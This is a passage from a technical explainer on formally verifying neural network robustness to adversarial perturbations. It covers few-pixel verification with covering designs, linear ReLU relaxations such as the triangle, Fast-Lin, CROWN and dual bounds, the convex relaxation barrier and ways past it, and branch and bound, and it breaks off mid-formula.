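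The method first searches changes to one pixel, then to two, and so on. It reached three pixels for networks on digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, and two for networks on the full 28 by 28 digits. On the smaller images, the average radius was 1.97 after the one-pixel stage, which took under 0.1 seconds per image, and 2.1 at the end. When used as an attack, the method was 1,050 times faster than DLV on MNIST.

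The lower bounds are guaranteed only if the Lipschitz constant rules out a class change between grid values. The paper also describes checking only the set of pixels with the largest drop in confidence, which can miss errors when there are more than two classes. For example, changing that set might cut the correct class to 0.40 while the other 0.60 is spread across nine classes, so the prediction stays right. Changing another set, which this check would skip, might cut the correct class only to 0.45 but raise a single other class to 0.55, making the prediction wrong.

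Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, credit an earlier tool, Calzone, as the first to verify deterministically that changing a few pixels cannot change a network's classification. An MNIST image has 1.6 × 10^10 sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five and 3.2 × 10^14 sets of six, so checking them one at a time is impractical. Calzone instead verifies larger sets, because a proof for a set of pixels also covers every subset. For example, if no change to 30 particular pixels can change the class, then no change to any four of them can either.

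The task is then to find a collection of large sets that contains every possible choice of t pixels, which mathematicians call a covering design. Seven pixels have 21 pairs, for example, but seven well-chosen triples contain all of them:

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}

Calzone tests each set of pixels with a fast relaxation. If the relaxation fails, Calzone covers that set with smaller ones, and once the sets are down to t pixels, it calls an exact MILP solver. The procedure is sound and complete. Like DLV, it holds most of the image fixed during each test, but its tests together cover every choice of t pixels.

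Larger sets require fewer tests, but the tests fail more often. CoVerD, Shapira and colleagues' successor to Calzone, estimates this trade-off before it starts. In one run, on an MNIST network with four changed pixels allowed, it could choose between 137,561 sets averaging 41 pixels and 292,561 sets averaging 34. The relaxation succeeded on about 66% of sets of 41 pixels and 94% of sets of 34, so CoVerD chose the smaller sets. It finished in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors, after 659,326 calls to the relaxation and none to the MILP solver. On average, CoVerD proved robustness 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five, and it completed some proofs for six.

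The relaxation was looser than necessary because it allowed all the pixels in a set to change at once, although the attacker can change only t. For example, suppose the linear formula is 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3, and each pixel starts at 0 and can rise to 1. The maximum is 6 if all three pixels can change, but 5 if only two can, which is the sum of the two largest contributions. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, showed how to compute these tighter bounds through a whole network, which made the leading verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks. Picking the most extreme dimensions is sound here because the t largest contributions give the exact maximum of a linear formula.

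*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that one set contain all the changed pixels. A case in its verifier can require only that at least one changed pixel be in a given place, while the others may be anywhere. With a budget of five pixels, 784 cases that each specify one changed pixel cover every attack on an MNIST image. When the relaxation can't settle a case, FocusBranch specifies a second pixel, and so on up to five, then uses an exact MILP solver. It can also start from covering designs, as Calzone does, and it samples some cases first to predict which plan will be quickest. The verifier is sound and complete if the MILP solver is.

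They tested 13 networks trained on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs. The time limit was 30 minutes per image for all but the largest, which had an hour. A candidate in the table is a correctly classified image for which no attack had already found an adversarial example. Each image is counted once per network.

| Pixels the attacker can change | Candidates | Proved robust | Share |
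|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

These shares exclude images already known to fail, so they are higher than the networks' overall robustness. With five pixels, CoVerD proved 100 of the same 740 candidates robust, and a version with the tighter bounds proved 375. Shapira and colleagues gave CoVerD five hours per image, so the shorter limit puts it at a disadvantage. Part of the improvement comes from processing many cases at once on a graphics processor, especially on convolutional networks, where FocusBranch mostly starts from the same kind of covering as the older tools.

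The networks in these tests are small compared with VGG16. Deng and colleagues tested the largest, which has 34,688 neurons, on only ten images with three changed pixels, and proved eight of nine candidates. On the CIFAR-10 network, which has 4,852 neurons, they proved four of five.

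## How does a linear relaxation of ReLU units prove robustness?

Tools that verify robustness to few-pixel attacks prove most of their cases with a fast relaxation, as do many verifiers of ordinary robustness. For ReLU units, the relaxation consists of linear inequalities, so a single linear program can cover all the activation patterns.

### The triangle

In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Rüdiger Ehlers used three inequalities for an unstable unit whose pre-activation z lies between l and u:

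- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·(z - l)/(u - l)

On a graph of a against z, the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The three inequalities enclose the triangle with these points as its corners. The two lower sides are the ReLU, and the upper side is the straight line between its ends. The ReLU of a stable unit is already a straight line, so it can be encoded exactly without a triangle.

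The triangle is the smallest region that works in an LP. The solutions of an LP's constraints form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex set that contains the bent line must also contain the line joining its ends, and therefore everything between the two, which is the whole triangle.

The MILP encoding gives the same triangle if d can take any value between 0 and 1. The encoding limits the output by a ≤ u·d and a ≤ z - l·(1 - d). Raising d loosens the first limit and tightens the second, so the largest possible output occurs where they are equal, at d = (z - l)/(u - l). Substituting this value into a ≤ u·d gives the upper side of the triangle.

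In the small network l = -2 and u = 2 for both units, so the upper side is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two units gives

y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2

and since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. Interval arithmetic gave 4. The bound improves because x2 cancels in the sum. But 3 is still above the class boundary of 2.5, so the LP doesn't prove the property.

If each input can move by at most r, the same calculation gives y ≤ 3r. The triangle relaxation therefore proves robustness up to r = 0.833, while interval arithmetic proves it only up to 0.625. The true radius is 1.25.

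### Why only a success counts

If the bounds l and u are correct, the relaxed LP includes all of the network's real behaviour, so its maximum is at least the network's. An LP maximum of 2.5 or less therefore proves the property.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) sets up one LP for each wrong label. Each LP minimises the correct class's score minus the wrong label's score, and the network is robust if every minimum is positive. Bounding this difference directly can prove robustness when bounding the two scores separately cannot. Suppose the correct class scores a1 + 1 and another class scores a1, where a1 lies between 0 and 2. The separate ranges, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, overlap, but the difference is always 1.

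An LP maximum above 2.5 does not show whether the network is robust. In the small network, the LP can reach 3 at the input (1, 0) by setting both units to 1.5. Both pre-activations are 1 there, so each real unit outputs 1 and y is 2. The LP's solution is therefore a spurious counterexample, like those from the sigmoid boxes. If the class boundary were 1.9, the LP would return the same solution, but (1, 0) would be a real adversarial example. Running the network on the input distinguishes the two cases. Even if the network classifies that input correctly, there may be an adversarial example elsewhere in the region.

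Proofs can fail very often. Wong and Kolter trained a digit classifier in the ordinary way and let each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their bound proved none of the test images robust. For 81.68% of the images, the classifier was already wrong or projected gradient descent found an adversarial example. Neither method determined whether the classifier was robust on the remaining 18.32%.

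They also suggested using the bound while a classifier is running, when the correct label is unknown. If the verifier proves that the class stays the same within distance epsilon of an input, that input cannot be an adversarial version of a correctly classified image within that distance, because the original image would have the same class. Flagging all other inputs catches every such attack, but also raises false alarms on harmless inputs for which the proof fails.

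### A tighter relaxation of the same unit

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) stress in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the triangle is the best convex relaxation of one ReLU on its own, not of the whole network. It depends only on the range of z, so it leaves out how z is computed from several inputs, each with its own range.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a stronger relaxation that still treats one unit at a time. In the small network, for example, x1 is at most 1, so z1 is at most 1 + x2. Since x2 is at least -1, 1 + x2 is never negative, so a1 ≤ 1 + x2. In the same way, a2 ≤ 1 - x2. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, which is the true maximum and proves the property.

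However, the number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so a verifier has to select a few useful ones. Computing the tightest relaxation of an entire network would be no easier than the original verification problem.

### Finding the bounds layer by layer

A verifier needs the bounds l and u on a unit's pre-activation before it can draw the triangle. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives these bounds exactly. For each unit in the second layer, an LP solver minimises and maximises the pre-activation, using the first layer's triangles as constraints. These bounds give the second layer's triangles, and the verifier repeats the process for each later layer up to the output.

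This takes two LPs for every unit after the first hidden layer, and then one for each wrong label. An ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 ReLUs, would need 500 LPs before the verifier could check the property. Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of units. The bounds within a layer don't depend on one another, so they solved each layer's LPs in parallel on a cluster with 1,000 nodes, but they still had to handle the layers in order.

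Loose bounds in an early layer make the triangles in later layers larger. Suppose the small network has another unit in a second hidden layer, with pre-activation z3 = a1 + a2 - 2. The sum a1 + a2 never exceeds 2, so this unit always outputs 0.

| How the verifier bounds z3 | Range of z3 | Largest output the LP allows |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | -2 to 0 | 0 |
| Triangle LPs | -2 to 1 | 1 |
| Interval arithmetic | -2 to 2 | 1.5 |

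With either approximate method, the verifier treats a stable unit as unstable. Any unit in a third hidden layer would then receive an input that can be 1 or 1.5 when it should always be 0.

In a ReLU network, this slack arises only at units the verifier cannot prove stable (*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, 2020). Small regions have few such units. Wong and Kolter found that in untrained networks with random weights, the relaxation was very accurate for small regions and became much weaker as the region grew.

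One of those networks had two inputs and four layers of 100 ReLUs, and each input could move by 0.05. Its first output varied between 1.81 and 1.85, and the relaxation's bounds were close to this range. Bounds that let every unit vary independently within its own range, as interval arithmetic does, ran from -11.68 to 13.47, more than 600 times as wide as the true range.

Ehlers tightened the bounds further by adding the negated property to the LP and repeating the whole calculation. In the small network, a counterexample needs y to be at least 2.5. Since y is at most x1 + 2, x1 must be at least 0.5, so neither z1 nor z2 can be below -0.5. With l = -0.5, the upper side of each triangle becomes a ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4, and

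y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The second round therefore proves the property that the first could not. The tighter bounds don't hold for every input in the region, only for possible counterexamples, but that is enough for the proof.

This works less well when many units contribute to the output. For example, the outputs of four copies of the network with separate inputs can sum to at most 8, but the LP's maximum is 12, so it can't rule out a sum of 10. To reach 10, the four copies of x1 would have to add up to at least 2. If three of them are 1, the fourth can still be -1, so no unit's bounds get tighter and repeating the calculation doesn't help. Ehlers's tool, Planet, stops repeating when the total change in the bounds falls below 1.0. On very large networks it can also stop after 5,000 updates, as long as it has updated every unit at least three times.

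### Bounds without an LP solver

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which avoids the LP solver. It keeps the triangle's upper side but replaces the two lower sides with a single lower bound, a ≥ s·z. Any slope s between 0 and 1 is valid, since s·z is then never above max(0, z).

With one line above each unit and one below, a computer can find an upper bound by substitution:

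1. Write the quantity to be bounded as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Write the pre-activations in terms of the layer before and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain, then take the largest value in the region.

The last step is to maximize the resulting linear expression. If each input can move by up to r, the maximum is the expression's value at the reference input plus r times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For the small network, substitution gives x1 + 2, whose maximum is 2 + 1 = 3, the same as the LP's. For a lower bound, the upper and lower lines swap roles.

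Several tools share this procedure and differ mainly in the slope s of the lower line. Fast-Lin uses s = u/(u - l), which makes the line parallel to the upper side. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), uses s = 1 if u ≥ -l and s = 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is (s·l² + (1 - s)·u²)/2.

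DeepPoly also uses a slope of 0 or 1, according to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that DeepPoly stores two numbers and two linear expressions for every unit, and substitutes these expressions backwards through the layers until only inputs are left.

The choice of slope doesn't affect the bound on y, because both units have positive weights and only the upper lines matter. It does affect a difference such as a1 - a2, whose true maximum is 2:

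| Lower line for a2 | a1 - a2 is at most | Maximum over the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1/2 + x2/2 + 1 | 2 |
| z2/2 (Fast-Lin) | x2 + 1 | 2 |
| z2 (CROWN) | -x1/2 + 3·x2/2 + 1 | 3 |

Slopes 0 and 1 leave equal areas here, and CROWN's rule picks 1 in a tie. The resulting bound is worse than the bound of 2 from interval arithmetic. Choosing the line that leaves the smallest area for each unit is therefore only a rule of thumb, since the best line also depends on what the rest of the network does with the unit's output. An LP solver avoids the problem because it keeps both lower lines. On large trained networks, though, Zhang and colleagues certified average radii up to 26% larger with CROWN's rule than with Fast-Lin.

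A deep network needs this substitution at every layer, because each layer's lines depend on that layer's l and u. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes the process as a greedy, approximate way to solve the two LPs per unit. According to Zhang and colleagues, the work for a network with m layers of n units grows as m²·n³ rather than exponentially, so doubling the depth quadruples the work and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

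These fast methods lose some precision, and choosing better lines cannot entirely recover it. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of units. This factor is about 9 for 10,000 units. The theorem is for distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs, and it concerns the worst case, so a method may do much better on a particular trained network. It also applies to the triangle LP, since LPs can be solved in polynomial time.

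Finding the largest provable radius takes several runs, because l and u change with the size of the region. Fast-Lin and CROWN use a binary search, increasing the radius after each successful proof and reducing it after each failure. They also work with other distance measures, and only the formula in the last step changes. For straight-line distance, for example, the formula uses the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. In the small network this gives y ≤ 2.41r, while the true maximum is 2r.

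Researchers still use substitution and the same closed formulas. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies them to networks that compress data and protect it against transmission errors in one step. The method also works for any activation function that can be bounded between two lines, and *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) constructs such lines for smooth functions. A later section covers the sigmoid.

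### Any feasible dual point gives a bound

Wong and Kolter arrived at almost the same calculation from the theory of linear programming. Take an LP that maximises y, multiply some of its inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up. If the left side comes out as y alone, the number on the right is an upper bound on y. In the small network, adding

- a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1
- a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1
- x1 ≤ 1

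gives y ≤ 3, once z1 and z2 are written out in terms of the inputs. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest bound is itself an LP, called the dual of the original one. A set of multipliers that meets the dual's constraints is a feasible dual point, whether or not it is the best.

A poor choice of multipliers can loosen the bound but can't make it false. If one also adds half of x2 ≤ 1 and half of -x2 ≤ 1, x2 still cancels and the result is y ≤ 4, the interval bound. Stopping the original LP early is riskier because the value reached may be below the maximum. An unfinished search might have reached only (0, 0) with both units at 1, where y is 2. That is below 2.5, but it doesn't prove that y always is, since the LP's maximum is 3.

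Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces a feasible dual point without an LP solver. For the small network, the pass works as follows.

1. Start at the output with the number 1, because y is the quantity to be bounded.
2. Multiply by the output weights. Both weights are 1, so each hidden unit receives 1.
3. Both units are unstable and have received a positive number, so multiply by u/(u - l), which is 0.5. Each unit passes on 0.5.
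4. Multiply by the input weights. The input x1 receives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and x2 receives 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.
5. Add up the bound. The reference input (0, 0) contributes 0. The allowed movement contributes 1 × (1 + 0) = 1. Each unstable unit contributes -l times the number it passed on, which is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The total is 3.

A unit that is always on leaves its number unchanged, and one that is always off replaces it with 0. If an unstable unit receives a negative number, the pass multiplies that number by a slope s between 0 and 1 and adds nothing in step 5. For a1 - a2, the second unit receives -1, and slopes of 0, 0.5 and 1 give bounds of 2, 2 and 3, as in the table of lower lines. All three bounds are valid because each slope corresponds to a different feasible dual point.

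Wong and Kolter set s to u/(u - l) everywhere to keep the pass simple. Weng and colleagues noticed that this choice gives the same layer-by-layer bounds as Fast-Lin, although the two groups started from different ideas. Salman and colleagues later showed that choosing s by CROWN's rule makes the dual calculation the same as CROWN.

The backward pass closely resembles the one that computes gradients in training, and the bound it produces changes smoothly enough with the weights to be trained on. Wong and Kolter used this to train classifiers to have a good bound. In a digit classifier trained this way, few units were unstable, and about 90% of the units in the third layer were always off for a typical image. Having few unstable units tightens the bound and reduces the computation. The classifiers trained on an LP bound that Tjeng and colleagues verified within seconds came from this method.

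With l and u fixed, the best dual bound equals the maximum of the triangle LP, so no choice of multipliers can bring the small network's bound below 3. Salman and colleagues proved that the dual of the exact problem, in which the ReLUs are not relaxed, has the same best bound.

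## How much precision does the relaxation lose, and how much time does it save?

In experiments from 2018 and 2019, verifiers lost far more precision by using the triangle relaxation than by then replacing the LP solver with substitution.

### What the LP solver adds

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with LPs on fully connected networks for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For each network, they took 100 test images and picked a random wrong label for each. They recorded each method's time on a single processor core and the largest radius it could prove, where the radius is the maximum change allowed to any pixel. Reluplex could also find the exact radius on two toy digit networks.

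| Network | Fast-Lin | LPs at every layer | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0309 in 3 ms | 0.0319 in 1.9 seconds | 0.0777 in 38 seconds |
| 3 layers of 20 units | 0.0229 in 6 ms | 0.0246 in 7.2 seconds | 0.0682 in 11.6 hours |

The LPs proved radii 3% and 7% larger than Fast-Lin's but took roughly 600 and 1,200 times as long. The exact radius was still 2.4 and 2.8 times as large as the LP's. Adding a third layer multiplied Reluplex's running time by about 1,100 but only doubled Fast-Lin's.

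According to the paper's abstract, Fast-Lin and a companion method come within 35% of the LPs, usually around 10%, and run 33 to 14,000 times faster. The 35% and the 14,000 both come from the toy networks, with other distance measures. On networks with 1,024 units per layer, Weng and colleagues could compare only two and three layers, because LPs became impractical above about 4,000 units. On these networks, Fast-Lin's radius was about 9% smaller than the LP's, and it ran 133 times faster with two layers and 47 times faster with three. Even this comparison used a faster version of the LP method, which took the bounds on the hidden units from Fast-Lin and solved an LP only at the output.

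According to the abstract, the fast methods also bounded networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 units within tens of seconds. There are no LP results for comparison on these networks. The seven-layer network had 1,024 units per layer, and the networks with more than 10,000 units had fewer layers.

For the larger networks, the only check on Fast-Lin's precision is an attack. The true radius lies between the radius Fast-Lin proves and the size of the smallest change with which the attack succeeds.

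| Network | Proved by Fast-Lin | Smallest change found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 6.7 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 16 |
| Photographs, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0235 | 14 |
| Photographs, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0187 | 21 |

On the digit networks, the attack had to change the input by about the same amount at every depth, while the proved radius fell by almost three quarters as depth increased. The attack could have missed closer adversarial examples in the deeper networks, but on the toy networks it came within 4% and 19% of the exact radius. The growing gap between the attack's distance and the proved radius therefore probably comes mostly from the bounds, which start each layer from ranges that are already too wide.

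### The best bound that triangles allow

Salman and colleagues asked how much better a verifier could do with the same triangles and unlimited computing time. They solved the LPs for every hidden unit exactly, about 100 million in total, which took the equivalent of one processor running for more than 22 years. They estimate that ten images on a single network of 10,000 units would take one processor about 11 days.

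One set of tests used digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The table gives the share of test images that each method proved robust. The MILP column comes from the exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, with a one-hour time limit. The "not refuted" column gives the share of images that the classifier labeled correctly and for which the MILP solver found no failure, so the share that is actually robust lies between that column and the MILP column.

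| Training | Change per pixel | Not refuted | MILP | Best triangle LP | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 89.8% | 86.5% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.6% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 83.8% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| LP bound | 0.1 | 85.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

In the first row, solving every LP exactly proved another 8.7% of the images robust, and the MILP solver proved a further 12.9%. The first three rows show the same network with increasingly large regions. When the allowed change rose from 0.02 to 0.05, the share of images that the best LP proved robust fell from 73.6% to 2.1%, although almost half the images had no known adversarial example. The exact solver did little better at 0.05 because it rarely finished within an hour.

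The classifier in the last row was trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. The MILP solver settled every image, and the LP missed only 2.8%. The precision lost therefore depends heavily on the weights, and even a loose relaxation can be useful if the network is trained to suit it.

Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest provable radius on ten images from each collection, using networks with up to nine hidden layers. The proved radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change an attack found for ordinary and adversarially trained digit networks, and 1.5 to 2 times smaller for photographs. The exact LPs did not come close to closing this gap. To save time, the researchers stopped each LP search once it was within 5% of the substitution radius, so they could have missed a small improvement but not a factor of 1.5.

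The triangle LP's bound is known as the convex relaxation barrier because better lines or dual multipliers can only bring other bounds closer to it. A tighter bound requires information that the triangles leave out.

### What the triangles leave out

In the small ReLU network, the triangle LP reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where it allows both units to output 1.5. Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of points on the real ReLU. For example, the point (z, a) = (1, 1.5) is three quarters of (2, 2) plus one quarter of (-2, 0).

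Each unit alone could behave like that on average, but the two can't do it together. If z1 and z2 are each 2 in three quarters of the mixture, then both are 2 at the same time in at least half of it. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, x1 would have to be 2 there, which is outside the square. The LP allows this combination because each triangle depends only on the range of its own unit.

The separate ranges put the pair (z1, z2) anywhere in a square with sides of length 4. The real pairs fill only the diamond where |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which has half the area. A verifier can learn this by bounding z1 + z2 as well as z1 and z2, and all three turn out to be at most 2. Since a1 + a2 is the largest of 0 and these three quantities,

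a1 + a2 ≤ 2

This single joint constraint lowers the bound on y from 3 to 2, the true maximum.

### Ways past the barrier

Several kinds of relaxation use information that the triangles leave out. The following table shows their bounds for the small network. The last column gives the largest distance at which each bound still proves robustness with the class boundary at 2.5.

| Relaxation | y is at most | Proves robustness up to |
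|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | 0.625 |
| One triangle per unit | 3 | 0.833 |
| One quadratic curve per unit | 2.5 | 1 |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41 | 1.04 |
| Joint constraint on both units | 2 | 1.25 |

The most direct way to reduce the loss of precision is to use joint constraints, also called multi-neuron relaxations. These take longer to compute because there are many possible groups of units, and each group needs its own bounds on sums and differences. A layer with 100 unstable units has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the extra running time as significant when a tool computes joint constraints for all units. The paper's method uses a heuristic to choose a small subset of units, computes joint constraints for those and keeps single-unit bounds for the rest.

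The stronger single-unit inequalities from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* also reach the true maximum here. In that paper's experiments on trained networks, a fast version of the method outperformed the strongest algorithm limited by the barrier, so getting past the barrier doesn't always require a slow solver.

**Semidefinite programs.** A ReLU with input z and output a satisfies a·(a - z) = 0, because a is either 0 or z. Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this equation describes the ReLU exactly. A semidefinite program treats every product of two quantities, such as a1·a2 or a1·x1, as a new unknown. It requires that the square of any weighted sum, written in terms of these unknowns, never be negative. The actual products always meet this condition, so the relaxation is sound.

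Adding the equations for the two units of the small network and rearranging gives

(a1 + a2 - x1)² + (a1 - a2 - x2)² = x1² + x2²

The right side is at most 2, so a1 + a2 - x1 is at most √2. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The solver looks for combinations like this automatically. This bound proves the property with the boundary at 2.5, which the triangles cannot do.

The semidefinite program has an unknown for each product of two unit outputs, so a network with 1,000 units needs 500,500 of them, counting squares. The number of unknowns in a triangle LP grows only in proportion to the number of units. Salman and colleagues point out that the semidefinite program is tighter on some networks, but the triangle LP can be tighter when a layer has only one unit. They also saw no clear way to extend the semidefinite method beyond ReLUs, for instance to units that output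 the largest of several inputs.

**Curves.** A verifier can also replace the straight lines with polynomials. For z between -2 and 2, the ReLU differs from z²/4 + z/2 + 1/8 by at most 1/8. Using this for both units gives

y ≤ x1 + (x1² + x2²)/2 + 1/2 ≤ 2.5

The squares keep some of the connection between the units, because z1² + z2² depends on both inputs in a way that no linear function can represent. But composing polynomials quickly increases the number of terms. Raising a set with h terms to the power k produces on the order of h^k terms, and a deep network repeats this at every layer.

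Ladner and Althoff (2023) note in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* that linear enclosures are often too loose, and that nonlinear ones soon become infeasible in deep networks. Their method refines the enclosure only at selected units, using derivatives to estimate how strongly each unit affects the output. It repeats until it proves the property or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. They report speeds up to a thousand times those of a naive approach.

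The other main remedy is to split an unstable unit into its on and off cases, which eliminates that unit's relaxation error, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes.

### Limits on every fast method

Weng and colleagues' hardness theorem covers every polynomial-time method, including all those in the table. Unless P = NP, none of these methods can guarantee a factor of (1 - o(1))·ln n, where n is the number of units and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows.

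The proof starts from set cover, which asks for the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element of some list. The network has one input per set, where 1 means "chosen" and 0 means "not chosen". For each element, the network computes 1 - max(0, 1 - s), where s is the sum of the inputs for the sets that contain the element. This is much like the treatment of clauses in the 3SAT proof. The output is positive only if the chosen sets cover all the elements. The reference input is all zeros and choosing a set adds 1 to the distance from it, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example equals the size of the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that size to within this factor unless P = NP. Inputs between 0 and 1 would allow fractions of sets to be chosen, so the full proof adds one more hidden unit per input to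 handle them.

This construction shows why the theorem applies only when distance is the sum of the changes. If distance were the largest single change, it would be no greater for choosing all the sets than for choosing one, so the radius wouldn't depend on the size of the smallest cover. Most of the image experiments above use the largest single change, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

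The limit also applies to some algorithms that take more than polynomial time. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that 3SAT needs exponential time, there is a fixed c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm can give the same guarantee in 2^(o(n^c)) time.

For some functions, a given relaxation produces imprecise bounds on every ReLU network that computes them, so building or training a different network does not help. Earlier work had shown that interval arithmetic has this limit even for some convex functions of one input. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studied piecewise linear functions and showed that with tighter relaxations, more functions of one input can be computed by networks that the relaxation analyses exactly. Tighter relaxations can also allow exponentially more such networks for the same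 function. With multi-unit relaxations, a single-layer network is enough for every piecewise linear function of one input.

With several inputs, single-unit relaxations fail even on simple functions. Baader and colleagues proved that no single-unit relaxation, however precise, can exactly analyse ReLU networks for the class of functions that are convex and never decrease as an input grows. The larger of two inputs, max(x1, x2), belongs to this class. A network can compute it as x1 + max(0, x2 - x1). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives

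x1 + (x2 - x1 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2

which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. This calculation covers only one way of writing the function, but the theorem means that rewriting the network cannot solve the problem in general.

Relaxing units jointly helps, but it does not make a verifier complete. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that multi-unit relaxations face a barrier of their own. A network with one input x between -1 and 1 shows how precision can be lost between layers:

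- a1 = max(0, x) and a2 = max(0, -x)
- a3 = max(0, a1 - a2)
- y = a1 - a3

At most one of a1 and a2 is ever positive, and y is always 0. But a convex relaxation of the first layer must include the average of the layer's outputs at x = 1 and x = -1, where a1 and a2 are both 0.5. Then a1 - a2 is 0, so a3 in the second layer can be 0, and y reaches 0.5. This happens even with the tightest convex relaxation of a1 and a2 together. Relaxing both layers as one block would fix this example.

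Mao and colleagues found two ways to make multi-unit relaxations exact again. The first adds a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU units to the network, a method that does not work for single-unit relaxations. The second divides the input region into convex pieces and analyses each separately. Single-unit relaxations need more pieces than multi-unit ones. In the example, two pieces are enough. If x is at least 0, a1 and a3 both equal x, and if x is at most 0, both are 0, so the bound on y is 0 in each half.

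## How does splitting into cases recover the lost precision?

Cutting the input region in two made the relaxation exact in the last example. Branch and bound applies the same idea to any ReLU network, usually by splitting on the state of a unit instead of the value of an input:

1. Bound the output over the whole region with a relaxation. If the bound proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable unit and create two cases. In one the unit is on and in the other it is off, so neither case needs a triangle for it.
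3. Bound each case, drop those whose bound proves the property, and split the rest again.

The search ends when no cases remain, which proves the property, or when the verifier finds a real adversarial example.

For the small network with the class boundary at 2.5, the search goes as follows.

| Case | y is at most | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| Unit 1 off | z2/2 + 1 | 2 |
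| Unit 1 on | z1 + z2/2 + 1 | 3 |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | z1 | 2 |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 on | z1 + z2 | 2 |

The first split settles one side. On the other side, the bound stays at 3 because the triangle relaxation still allows unit 2 to output 1 at the input (1, 1), where its true output is 0. Splitting unit 2 on that side removes the error, and the three cases together prove that y never exceeds 2.

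Solving one LP for each of the four activation patterns would have taken less work than computing these five bounds. Splitting saves work in larger networks, where settling a case after a few splits removes the need to check each pattern consistent with those splits, as in a MILP solver's search.

### Hundreds of bounds at a time

Early branch-and-bound verifiers called an LP solver for every case, which could take seconds each time. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced the solver with CROWN's substitution procedure. Substitution is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many cases in one batch. They used batches of 200 to 400 cases.

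Where CROWN picks the slope of each lower line by a fixed rule, Xu and colleagues adjust the slopes by gradient descent, a method now known as alpha-CROWN. For a1 - a2 in the small network, substitution gives a maximum of

|1/2 - s| + 1/2 + s + 1

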